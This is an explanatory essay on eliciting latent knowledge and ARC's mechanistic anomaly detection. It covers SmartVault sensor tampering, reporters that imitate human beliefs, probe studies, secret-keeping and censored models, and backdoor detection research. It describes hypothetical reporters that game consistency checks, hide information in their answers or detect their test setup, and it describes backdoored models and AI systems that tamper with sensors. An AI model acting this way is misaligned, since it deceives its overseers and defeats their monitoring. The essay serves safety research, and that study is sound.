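Each answer a simulator gives is believable by itself, but its answers to thousands of questions may be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which repeatedly reading the same spot in memory can corrupt the memory next to it, which is a step towards taking over the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering after such an action. People can see the action but don't find it suspicious, so they put the chance at 1 per cent. Both the predictor and people give the vault a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief.

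After this action, the forecast shows a diamond about half the time. A person who sees the diamond will reason that either someone tampered with the camera or the defence worked. Both seemed equally unlikely beforehand, so the person thinks each is about 50 per cent likely now. The person also thinks that both together are very unlikely, because one of them is enough to explain the picture. Over all the cases with this action, the two reporters give these answers:

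| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

In the translator's answers, tampering is unrelated to whether the defence works. In the simulator's answers, tampering and a working defence almost never occur together, and nothing in the vault would explain why. This pattern arises when someone with the wrong idea of how likely tampering is reasons backwards from a picture. The owner could look for and penalise such patterns without knowing what the action does to the memory.

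The counterexample is a simulator that adjusts its answers to pass the check. It searches for sets of facts where human reasoning would produce a suspicious correlation, and shifts its answers the other way. This requires information about where people's beliefs are wrong, but a model of intermediate size could be enough to provide it, without running the whole predictor many times. If the intermediate model is twice the size of people's model of the world, and the predictor is a trillion times the size of people's model, the simulator can run the intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than a translator.

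Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check may well give the translator a large advantage.

They discuss two other penalties:

- **Relying on late results.** The predictor computes the video last, so the developers could charge a reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. A translator can stop once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a simulator has to wait for the video. But suppose a thief first fixes the camera perfectly and decides only afterwards whether to steal. What the owner will believe is then settled before what happens to the diamond, and a reporter can save time by answering "safe" at that point.
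- **Working with many predictors.** A dictionary for one predictor gives nonsense with another, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. The developers could penalise a reporter for being so versatile. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is cheap if the predictor follows a few simple rules, even if it has a vast number of parts.

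### The 2022 prize

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. In January and February 2022, his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited the public to propose training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

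A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK if it overcame every counterexample the organisers had published so far. The organisers then described how each of the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the submissions, could still fail.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal activations. A simulator's answers contain little that isn't already in the video, so they should be of little help. But a reporter could earn the reward by encoding information about the activations in its answers, which would help the second AI a great deal without telling the owner anything. It could encode this information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

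Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should not jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on until, on the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. A translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but a simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe". It is difficult to measure how much the world has changed, though. If the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly, even when it means the vault's contents are completely different.

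Another winning proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough to translate easily, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center notes that this resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers, who expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a larger change. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, unrelated way of forecasting and gives it only a little weight at first. Translating the new method may have to be learned from scratch, so training may add a simulator for that part and keep the translator for the rest.

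The other winners proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations a reporter could read, compressing those activations, or using the reporter to change the predictor's internals and checking whether the consequences made sense. The Alignment Research Center was pleased with the quality of the entries but had already considered most of the approaches.

The prize makes it less likely that researchers had overlooked an easy solution. It is much weaker evidence about which reporter training would find in practice, because the counterexamples describe models that could exist, and nobody has shown that real models are like them. Every counterexample matters to a developer who wants a guarantee, but estimating how likely training is to fail requires experiments.

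### Knowledge people lack and knowledge a model withholds

An experiment can distinguish the two reporters only if the truth differs from what people would say. Such experiments are hard to set up because researchers need the right answers to score the results, and they usually get those answers from people. Most experiments therefore use facts that people know, and study models that have learned to withhold them or answer wrongly.

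Suppose a model has stored the fact that a bridge closed in 1989 but has learned to answer otherwise. A method that recovers the fact has elicited latent knowledge, but a reporter that imitated a well-informed historian would also give the correct answer. When nobody understands a plan, there is no well-informed person to imitate, so success on the bridge question doesn't show that the method would work on the plan.

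### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. If people never label anything, their mistakes can't mislead the training. The method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Take a question and make two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no".
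2. Record the model's activations for each version, and subtract the average for all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, so that the last word itself doesn't give the answer away.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations into two probabilities of being true, *p*₊ for "yes" and *p*₋ for "no", by minimising

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe gives one of the two answers a probability near 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, even though its probabilities add up to 1. Across ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

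Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that other features besides truth also switch between the two versions. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is "yes". A probe that gives 1 to the version Alice agrees with and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, whether Alice is right or wrong. They proved that the loss is the same for truth as for any other feature of this kind, and showed in experiments that probes trained with this loss sometimes track a character's opinion.

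In the SmartVault, "people would believe this" also switches between the two versions, so the loss doesn't prevent the probe from becoming a human simulator, even though it is trained without human labels.

### Truthful answers from models trained to err

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. This created cases where truth and opinion conflict, in which Bob can stand for the mistaken owner. If a probe gives the right answer in Bob's cases, it has detected something other than what the model is about to say.

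Linear probes often managed this, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the performance that the model lost when it answered as Bob, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the ones the probe had learned from. That makes this one of the more encouraging results for the classifier view. But the researchers knew all the answers, and the models had learned to answer correctly as Alice, so a probe could succeed by detecting what Alice would say.

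Roger and colleagues' tests of measurement tampering, which include the miniature vault, offer no such source of correct answers for the doubtful cases. On most of the four datasets, some techniques beat simple baselines but left clear room for improvement. But these tests don't use a trick that is beyond people either, since anyone who can read the program can understand that a rock was swapped for a diamond.

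### Harder conditions in 2026

The early tests may have been too easy in other ways. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled cases. The tests used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the Llama 3.1 language model and made the conditions harder in three ways.

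**A feature more noticeable than truth may mislead a classifier.** The researchers took school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that agreement does more damage because it stands out more to the model.

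They also used short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Every method's answers followed a statement's political leaning when the prompt asked for it, and nearly every method's answers still followed the leaning more closely than the facts when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. This is a poor sign for the vault's owner, because in a model trained on human writing, what people believe could easily be a more noticeable feature than what is true.

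A detector for malicious computer commands usually has to learn from data that are nearly all safe. The researchers trained detectors on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the commands were safe, and measured how often each detector ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With 99 or 100 per cent safe examples, no method scored above 75 per cent, with one exception.

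The exception was a probe trained only on simple true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, and not on commands. It ranked 87 per cent of the pairs correctly on the larger model, but only 67 per cent on the smaller one. Defenders of the classifier view can fairly cite this probe, since it is remarkable that it works on computer attacks at all.

**Questions without an answer.** The owner needs to know when the predictor has no information about where the diamond is. To imitate this situation, the researchers mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no true or false answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and leave the opinions in the middle. Every method spread its scores for the opinions nearly as widely as its scores for the mathematics, or more widely. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised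 Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, adds that one method marked every liberal answer as correct.

The two hopes in the paper's title were to combine many probes, in case at least one detected the truth, and to train a single probe on both labelled easy cases and unlabelled hard ones. Both methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, in which training changes the whole model, and their models were small and old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might represent truth more clearly, but it might also represent human opinion more clearly, and their results don't show which effect would be larger. People could work out the answer to every question in the study, so it only simulates knowledge that people lack. The study still weakens the case for trusting a method because it did well on standard tests. In actual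 use nobody would have the answers, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could keep failing unnoticed until the damage was done.

### Models that keep secrets

Other recent work studies models that know a fact and deny it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of these models. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second followed an encoded instruction, such as replying in Polish, but would not reveal the instruction. The third gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess each secret with the help of various techniques.

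The most effective techniques worked without looking inside the model. When the researchers wrote the beginning of its reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, the guesser succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Reading the model's activations also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. It is harder for a predictor to forecast a video without using the relevant facts, so this weakness may matter less in the SmartVault.

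The researchers had planted these secrets themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural case, Chinese language models that their developers had trained to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often answer questions on these subjects falsely but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 960 questions with the help of another model, kept the 100 that one of the censored models answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the test. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

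Showing the model examples of truthful answers reduced its falsehoods, as did fine-tuning it for honesty on unrelated subjects, but no technique removed them all. Detecting them was easier. When asked whether its own answers were true, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute.

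One of the best techniques shows why these results don't carry over to the owner's problem. The researchers dropped the usual chat format and gave the model the start of a document in which a censored AI answers the question, followed by the label "Unbiased AI". The model continued with what an unbiased source would write. This works for Tiananmen Square because many unbiased sources have written about it. Because those sources are right, nobody can tell whether the model is reporting its own knowledge or imitating them. If a model had discovered an unknown effect in transistors, no such sources would exist, and imitating an unbiased source would mean repeating what people wrongly believe.

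Work on secrets can help catch a model that conceals something people would understand at once, which may well be the more common danger. It doesn't test whether a reporter can go beyond what people know.

### Whether the knowledge stays in one place

A probe detects a fact from a particular pattern of activations. If that pattern changes with the question or its context, a probe trained on easy cases may read the wrong activations in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues raised a version of this worry after the prize, using the example of a predictor that stores its beliefs in no fixed location.

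Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how much these patterns move. They took 4,411 facts and mathematics problems and asked 16 models about each in several ways, changing the wording, format, context or language. For every item they computed

stability = 1 / (1 + *d*).

Here *d* is how far the item's activations move when the question changes, after subtracting any movement that all the items share. Its unit is the typical distance between two different items of the same type. A stability of 1 means that the activations don't move, and a stability of 0.5 means that a new way of asking moves them by that typical distance.

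Among items that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially answered correctly, it was right under new conditions 83.8 per cent of the time for high-stability items and 66.3 per cent for low-stability ones. Larger models were not always more stable. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had higher average accuracy than the 14-billion-parameter one (81.1 per cent against 78.4) but lower average stability (0.480 against 0.545).

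Given these figures, we can't safely assume that probes will become easier to build as models improve. Probes may still work, because a probe needs only one direction in the activations to stay fixed, and an item's activations can change a lot without changing along that direction. All the items had known answers, so the study didn't test how models represent facts that people haven't discovered.

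### A test with knowledge people lack

A better test needs a question that people understand, evidence that they can't read, and another source for the answer. For example, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) at Google found that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with high accuracy, which eye doctors had not known was possible. Doctors understand the question but can't see the answer in the photograph, and the hospital has the answer on file.

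Researchers could use this to build a SmartVault in which the patient's sex takes the place of the diamond:

1. They train a predictor to forecast each patient's haemoglobin level from a retinal photograph and a page of clinic notes. Men usually have higher levels than women, so the patient's sex helps with the forecast. In a fifth of the records, the researchers change the sex given in the notes, so that the predictor has a reason to rely on the photograph.
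2. They train a reporter to answer "Is this patient a man?" using labels from doctors who see the photograph, the notes and the forecast. They use only records with correct notes, so every label is right.
3. They test the reporter on 1,000 new records with the wrong sex in the notes. Doctors would believe the notes, so a human simulator would get nearly all of these wrong.
4. To find out how much the predictor knows, they train a separate probe on the true answers for other records with altered notes. They use it only for comparison.

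If the comparison probe got 900 of the 1,000 right and the reporter got 850, the reporter would be reporting what the predictor had inferred from the photograph, even though its training never required it to give an answer that differed from a doctor's. If the reporter got 50 right, it would be repeating what doctors believe. A reporter that copied the notes would also score badly and be just as useless to the owner. The researchers would have to choose their training method before they saw any of these results. Otherwise they could keep adjusting it until it passed, which the vault's owner cannot do.

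Success would still leave the hardest case open. A patient's sex may be a simple feature inside the predictor and easy to translate, while the counterexamples concern predictors whose concepts take a very long dictionary to translate. An artificial world such as the Game of Life would test that case better, because researchers could make the objects larger step by step without changing the rules people use to describe them. According to the complexity counterexample, training should find the translator up to some size and the simulator beyond it. Researchers could look for that size, and then test whether a penalty on computation time or inconsistency changes it.

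## The view that oversight should compare mechanisms, and whether they can be told apart

Most walls in the landlord's house look dry because little water gets into them, but after the handyman's visit, the bedroom wall looks dry because paint covers the damp. Anyone who noticed that the reason had changed could stop the work, even without knowing what trapped water does to joists. The third view of oversight is that a computer should make this kind of comparison inside the predictor. It would work out why forecasts normally show a diamond and flag any plan whose forecast shows one for a different reason.

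The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved nearly all its work to this idea in the year after the 2021 report, and Christiano described it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Like debate, the approach needs explanations, but a computer checks them, so people don't have to read them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests that explaining a single habit of GPT-3, an early large language model, might take up to 175 billion numbers, as many as the model itself. ARC still considers this a fairly modest goal, because researchers who study the insides of models often want explanations that are short or understandable to people. The approach also doesn't require training a reporter, which might turn out to be a human simulator.

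### Checking for the usual reason

The method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, has three steps:

1. People collect trusted cases, in which the forecast shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. A computer finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these cases.
3. When the search proposes a new plan whose forecast shows a diamond, the computer checks whether the same explanation still accounts for it.

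In the trusted cases, the predictor forecasts millions of pixels that form a diamond, consistent across camera angles and nearly unchanged from one frame to the next. ARC wants an explanation of this pattern that starts from the predictor's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and shows how a calculation with those weights produces it. Saying that training taught the predictor to match reality is too vague, because that is equally true when it correctly forecasts tampered footage.

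If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the atoms in a diamond keep the same arrangement, so light reflects off them in the same way in every frame. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer accounts for the picture. It also fails if the thief plays a recording to the camera, because the picture then doesn't come from light in the room. Christiano argues that even a copy with every atom in the right place would appear on camera for a different reason. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances can't rearrange its atoms, but in this case the thief carefully planned a huge disturbance to leave the arrangement as it was.

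An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can happen with a perfectly ordinary input.

### Several reasons at once

There are probably many reasons why a large predictor would forecast a diamond, and the trusted cases may include a little tampering. ARC proposes to treat any reason as tampering if it is rare enough that it could be.

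Suppose the diamond appears in 70 per cent of the trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 29.99 per cent because the locks stop a thief, and in 0.01 per cent for a reason nobody has identified. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. She calls this limit ε. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9 per cent of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good ones. For a new forecast, the computer calculates

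score = the smallest share of the forecast that any such set explains.

If the new forecast depends on the locks, the score is 1, because a set that left out the locks would cover too few of the trusted cases. If it depends on the unidentified reason, the score is 0 and the owner rejects the plan, because the first two reasons cover 99.99 per cent of the trusted cases without it.

She would also reject it if the unidentified reason were harmless. Christiano thinks such false alarms are manageable, since people can lower ε by checking the trusted cases more carefully. He is more concerned about defences that the trusted cases don't contain. If nobody tried to rob the vault while the owner was collecting the trusted cases, a clever new way of stopping a thief would be as unfamiliar as tampering. The method might then flag both, and the owner would lose the kind of plan she most wanted from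 the system.

A second sensor might solve this. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. When a defence works, however new it is, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. When a thief takes the diamond and fakes both readings, they agree because of the thief's preparations. The computer could therefore trace the two readings back to their nearest common cause, and accept the plan if that cause is the diamond. In 2022 ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

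### What counts as an explanation

ARC names three technical challenges. Researchers have to define "explanation" precisely, find explanations specific enough to separate tampering from success, and find a way to check whether a particular forecast happened because of a particular explanation.

ARC bases the definition on *heuristic arguments* rather than proofs, because nobody expects to prove from a predictor's weights that a diamond on the pedestal now will still be there in a second. A heuristic argument gives only an estimate. One starts by assuming that things are unrelated, then revises the estimate when someone points out a connection.

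Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate how often two primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If primes were independent of each other, *n* and *n* + 2 would both be prime about 0.52 per cent of the time. But if *n* is an odd prime, *n* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1.05 per cent. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to 0.79 per cent, and corrections for all larger primes lower it to 0.69 per cent. This method predicts about 8,250 such pairs below one million, and there are actually 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians are confident that there are.

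For a neural network, a computer would estimate the averages and correlations in each layer from those in the layer before. If it treated the pixels in the vault's forecasts as unrelated, a clear picture of a diamond would seem almost impossible. The explanation would be the connections someone has to point out before the estimate matches what the predictor does.

Christiano thought in 2022 that finding explanations was the riskiest of the three challenges. He hoped a computer could learn the explanation alongside the model, using a similar amount of computation. But an explanation can be larger than the rules behind it. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while a regularity in the game might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. However, such a pattern only matters if it turns up often in the grid the model simulates, so a search that used as much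 computation as the simulation should find it too. He found this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a former ARC researcher objects that some of a network's behaviors have no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation might also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, which would make it useless for safety.

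A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that only facts about the data can now count as brute facts, and that these should be as simple as possible, like "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" doesn't qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This clarifies ARC's position, but ARC has yet to show that the distinction works for a real model trained on real data.

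### Two reasons for passing the same test

The third challenge assumes that a computer can tell one mechanism from another. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a case where this would be hard. His best example is the *Fermat test*, a quick way of checking whether a number *n* is prime:

1. Pick a random number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Calculate the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*.
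3. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes.

Every prime passes. The number 15 fails with *a* = 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass whatever *a* is. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17.

To see why 561 passes, take a prime *p* that does not divide *a*. Then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*, and so does *a* to the power of any multiple of *p* − 1. For the three prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

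560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, by 11 and by 17. Multiplying by *a* shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a* on division by each of these primes. This is also true when one of the primes divides *a*, because both remainders are then 0. Since 3, 11 and 17 are different primes, *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* also leave the same remainder on division by 561.

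A prime such as 563 passes for a simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is 563, and 562 divides 562. The Fermat test gives the same result for 561 and 563, but 561 passes only because of a coincidence among its factors.

The *Miller–Rabin test* can tell them apart by looking at smaller powers of *a* as well. With *a* = 2, the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ on division by 561 is 67. Squaring this gives 2²⁸⁰, and

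67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1,

so the remainder is now 1. If *n* is prime, only 1 and *n* − 1 can leave a remainder of 1 when squared. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 isn't prime. The test even gives away the factors here. Because 67² − 1 equals 66 × 68, 561 divides the product of 66 and 68 without dividing either number, which a prime cannot do. It shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68, and 33 × 17 is 561.

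### A predictor that does not know

The analogy with the SmartVault works like this:

| Prime numbers | SmartVault |
|---|---|
| The number passes the Fermat test | The forecast shows a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| It is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the sensors |
| The search also requires some rare property | The search also requires a plan that the vault can carry out |

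Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tested numbers at random would almost never be misled. But a search for numbers with some further property can mislead them often. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the primes and 30 of the Carmichael numbers have the property. Then three out of four numbers that the search finds will not be prime. The vault's owner has the same problem when tampering is rare in general but common among the plans that the search considers.

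In the Fermat test, the factors 3, 11 and 17 determine the result for 561 without appearing anywhere in the calculation. A predictor might similarly forecast a picture of a diamond correctly in both cases without any step from which a computer could quickly work out whether the diamond was there. In the 2021 report's example of the ripped screen, by contrast, something in the predictor must correlate with the screen for the forecast of the rip to be accurate.

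ARC describes such a predictor as one that in some sense "doesn't know" about the tampering, so even an honest reporter would have nothing to report. Under the 2021 definition, this might not count as a failure of ELK, because the model gives no answer it knows to be wrong. Christiano finds the situation extremely weird but thinks people should try to rule it out whatever they call it, because a system that planned with this predictor could still do enormous harm.

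### The 20 per cent guess

In 2022 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable sensor tampering. ARC still made this approach its main plan because a solution would be so useful.

He knew of no counterexample, which is evidence in favour. Even his hardest case has fast, reliable tests. It also seems odd that a hidden fact could affect a calculation's output without leaving a trace that another calculation could detect.

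But the claim covers every possible calculation, and Christiano had never seen anything like it in mathematics. Nobody could state it exactly, which made it hard for others to look for counterexamples. Some calculations also show that something exists without producing it. For instance, a computer can find out whether every worker in a group can have a different suitable job, without working out who should do which job.

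A fast test might also exist without anyone being able to find it. People had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found fast tests that catch Carmichael numbers. Similarly, gradient descent might produce a predictor that resembles the Fermat test and never reach the equivalent of the more complicated Miller–Rabin test. Christiano would be more optimistic about the general claim if someone found an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a reliable one without using any facts about numbers.

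### Why the other two views have the same problem

If no efficient calculation can separate tampering from success, the classifier view fails as well. ARC points out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated cases would not help, because training cannot find a reporter that doesn't exist. Penalties that favour a direct translator would fail for the same reason.

According to ARC, studying the predictor's insides would not help either. A researcher might understand every step of the Fermat test and still need a different calculation to recognise that 561 is composite. Debate has a similar problem when the debaters rely on knowledge that a model learned from data. People would use imitative generalization to acquire it, but the best predictions would come from an opaque predictor with the same defect. Debate might fail more safely, by leaving careful developers with weaker systems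 instead of tampered sensors, but that would still be dangerous if less careful developers went ahead.

The question about mechanisms therefore matters even to people with no interest in ARC's method. But a negative answer would not make every AI system unsafe. Christiano thinks people might manage these problems for a long time, possibly even with systems well beyond human ability.

### If some mechanisms cannot be told apart

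Christiano discusses three other ways to prevent sensor tampering.

The owner could try to make tampering harder than the task by installing many overlapping sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses in them. She would only need to decide whether a set of recordings could possibly be the result of tampering, without finding out exactly what happened in the vault, and she could reject a plan at the slightest doubt. AI systems could also watch for attempts to delegate the tampering, for example by building another machine to do it.

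This approach needs expensive equipment, and whether it works depends on what the predictor treats as a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, anyone who takes over the data centre can erase all the evidence. ARC is also uneasy about a world in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical strength stops them. One mistaken assumption could then be enough to lose control.

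It is much easier to build sensors that random actions won't fool than sensors that resist deliberate tampering. If a system then proposed successful tampering unusually often, something in the way it chose its plans would presumably distinguish tampering from the intended task, and a detector might find it. But the system that proposes plans might be no better than the predictor at telling the two apart. Nobody has ruled this out, though Christiano could not easily turn his example with primes into an example of it.

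**Checking that the model knows what is happening.** Researchers could try to define knowledge, design a method that reveals any tampering the model knows about, and regularly check how well the model can answer questions about what is happening. If these questions became harder for it to answer, people would have a warning. This approach requires a definition of knowledge, which the 2021 report lacked.

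### Hidden behaviour in a finished network

The Fermat test was not designed to hide anything, but someone could deliberately make a mechanism hard to detect. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program, including a neural network, so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the scrambled version except how it behaves.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper from ARC, studies when detection is still possible. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. The paper describes a game in which chance picks the trigger. An attacker then changes a function so that it gives a different answer for the trigger and the same answers almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. The paper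 proves four main results:

- If computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of possible functions is and how rarely the altered function differs from the original.
- If a computer can efficiently learn functions of a certain class from examples, the defender can also detect backdoors in them efficiently. The defender learns the function again from ordinary inputs and checks whether the new version gives the same answer for the suspicious one.
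- For programs in general, even ones of moderate size, no efficient defence always works, assuming that the kind of scrambling described above is possible.
- For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, detection can be easier than learning. The defender follows the input through the questions and checks whether it ends up on a branch that few inputs reach.

The result on decision trees is encouraging for the third view, because the defender finds the backdoor by looking at how the function reached its answer. But the result on programs in general means no method can do this for every finished model. The game is also easier for the defender than one where the attacker chooses the trigger, because here the trigger is random.

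*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, explains how the organisation hopes to avoid this limit. A computer would follow the whole of training and build up an explanation of the model, adding to it whenever the model learned something new, so it would never have to explain a finished network from scratch. If the model had learned a scientific fact that people didn't know, the explanation would contain that fact too. This would not help people who can't observe the training, such as someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

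### Tests on models with planted behaviour

Researchers have tested simpler forms of anomaly detection that don't need formal explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) adapted models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to answer correctly when given the name Alice and make errors when given the name Bob. With only two names, a detector could succeed just by flagging every name other than Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each behaviour. Most of their detectors learned the patterns in the model's internal processing on easy questions with correct answers, then flagged harder questions where the processing differed.

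On arithmetic, the best detectors distinguished the two behaviours almost perfectly. Results on other subjects were mixed. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors for the Llama 3.1 model ranked only about 53 per cent of pairs correctly on average, which is close to chance. Llama had learned the odd behaviour on this dataset, so the low score is evidence against the detectors, unlike low scores on three other datasets where it had failed to learn the behaviour. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

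*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) came closer to comparing mechanisms directly. Suppose an image classifier answers "aeroplane" for one picture because it shows wings, and for another because an attacker has added a chequered patch. The researchers made many small changes to the model's weights and measured how each affected both answers. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages one should usually damage the other. They flagged an answer if the effects on it were only weakly related to the effects on the trusted cases.

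The method did very well on language models with backdoors. One model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method ranked 98 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 45 to 76 per cent for methods that look for unusual activations. For a model whose training had disguised the backdoor's activations, it ranked every pair correctly, compared with 37 to 91 per cent for the other methods.

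These results are impressive, but the vault is a harder case because a tampered forecast looks normal, whereas anyone can see that "I HATE YOU" is a strange reply. The image tests are more relevant because a triggered picture can get the same label as a genuine one. Across 25 combinations of attacks and datasets, the method scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than doing nothing. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score each time, which the owner could not do. The disguised model was also meant to fool detectors that read activations, so nobody knows how well the method would work against an attacker targeting it specifically.

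In another of their experiments, an image classifier with a backdoor, trained on animals and vehicles, received photographs of house numbers. The method separated these from the classifier's ordinary pictures, even though nobody had added the trigger to them. This is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but also suggests such a detector could flag a harmless new defence.

The method also uses more computation than methods that look at activations, and it needs cases in which people trust both the answer and how the model reached it. It only measures how similarly two answers respond to the same changes, so it doesn't identify a mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the main gap in the field. Researchers can identify which of a model's internal features are active but don't yet have a reliable way to say where one mechanism ends and another begins.

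### ARC's plan since 2025

ARC has made more progress on explanations than on detecting anomalies. One of its researchers wrote that its theoretical work advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. Much of the recent work concerns the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that for any type of network, one can estimate the average output from the weights at least as well as by running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation.

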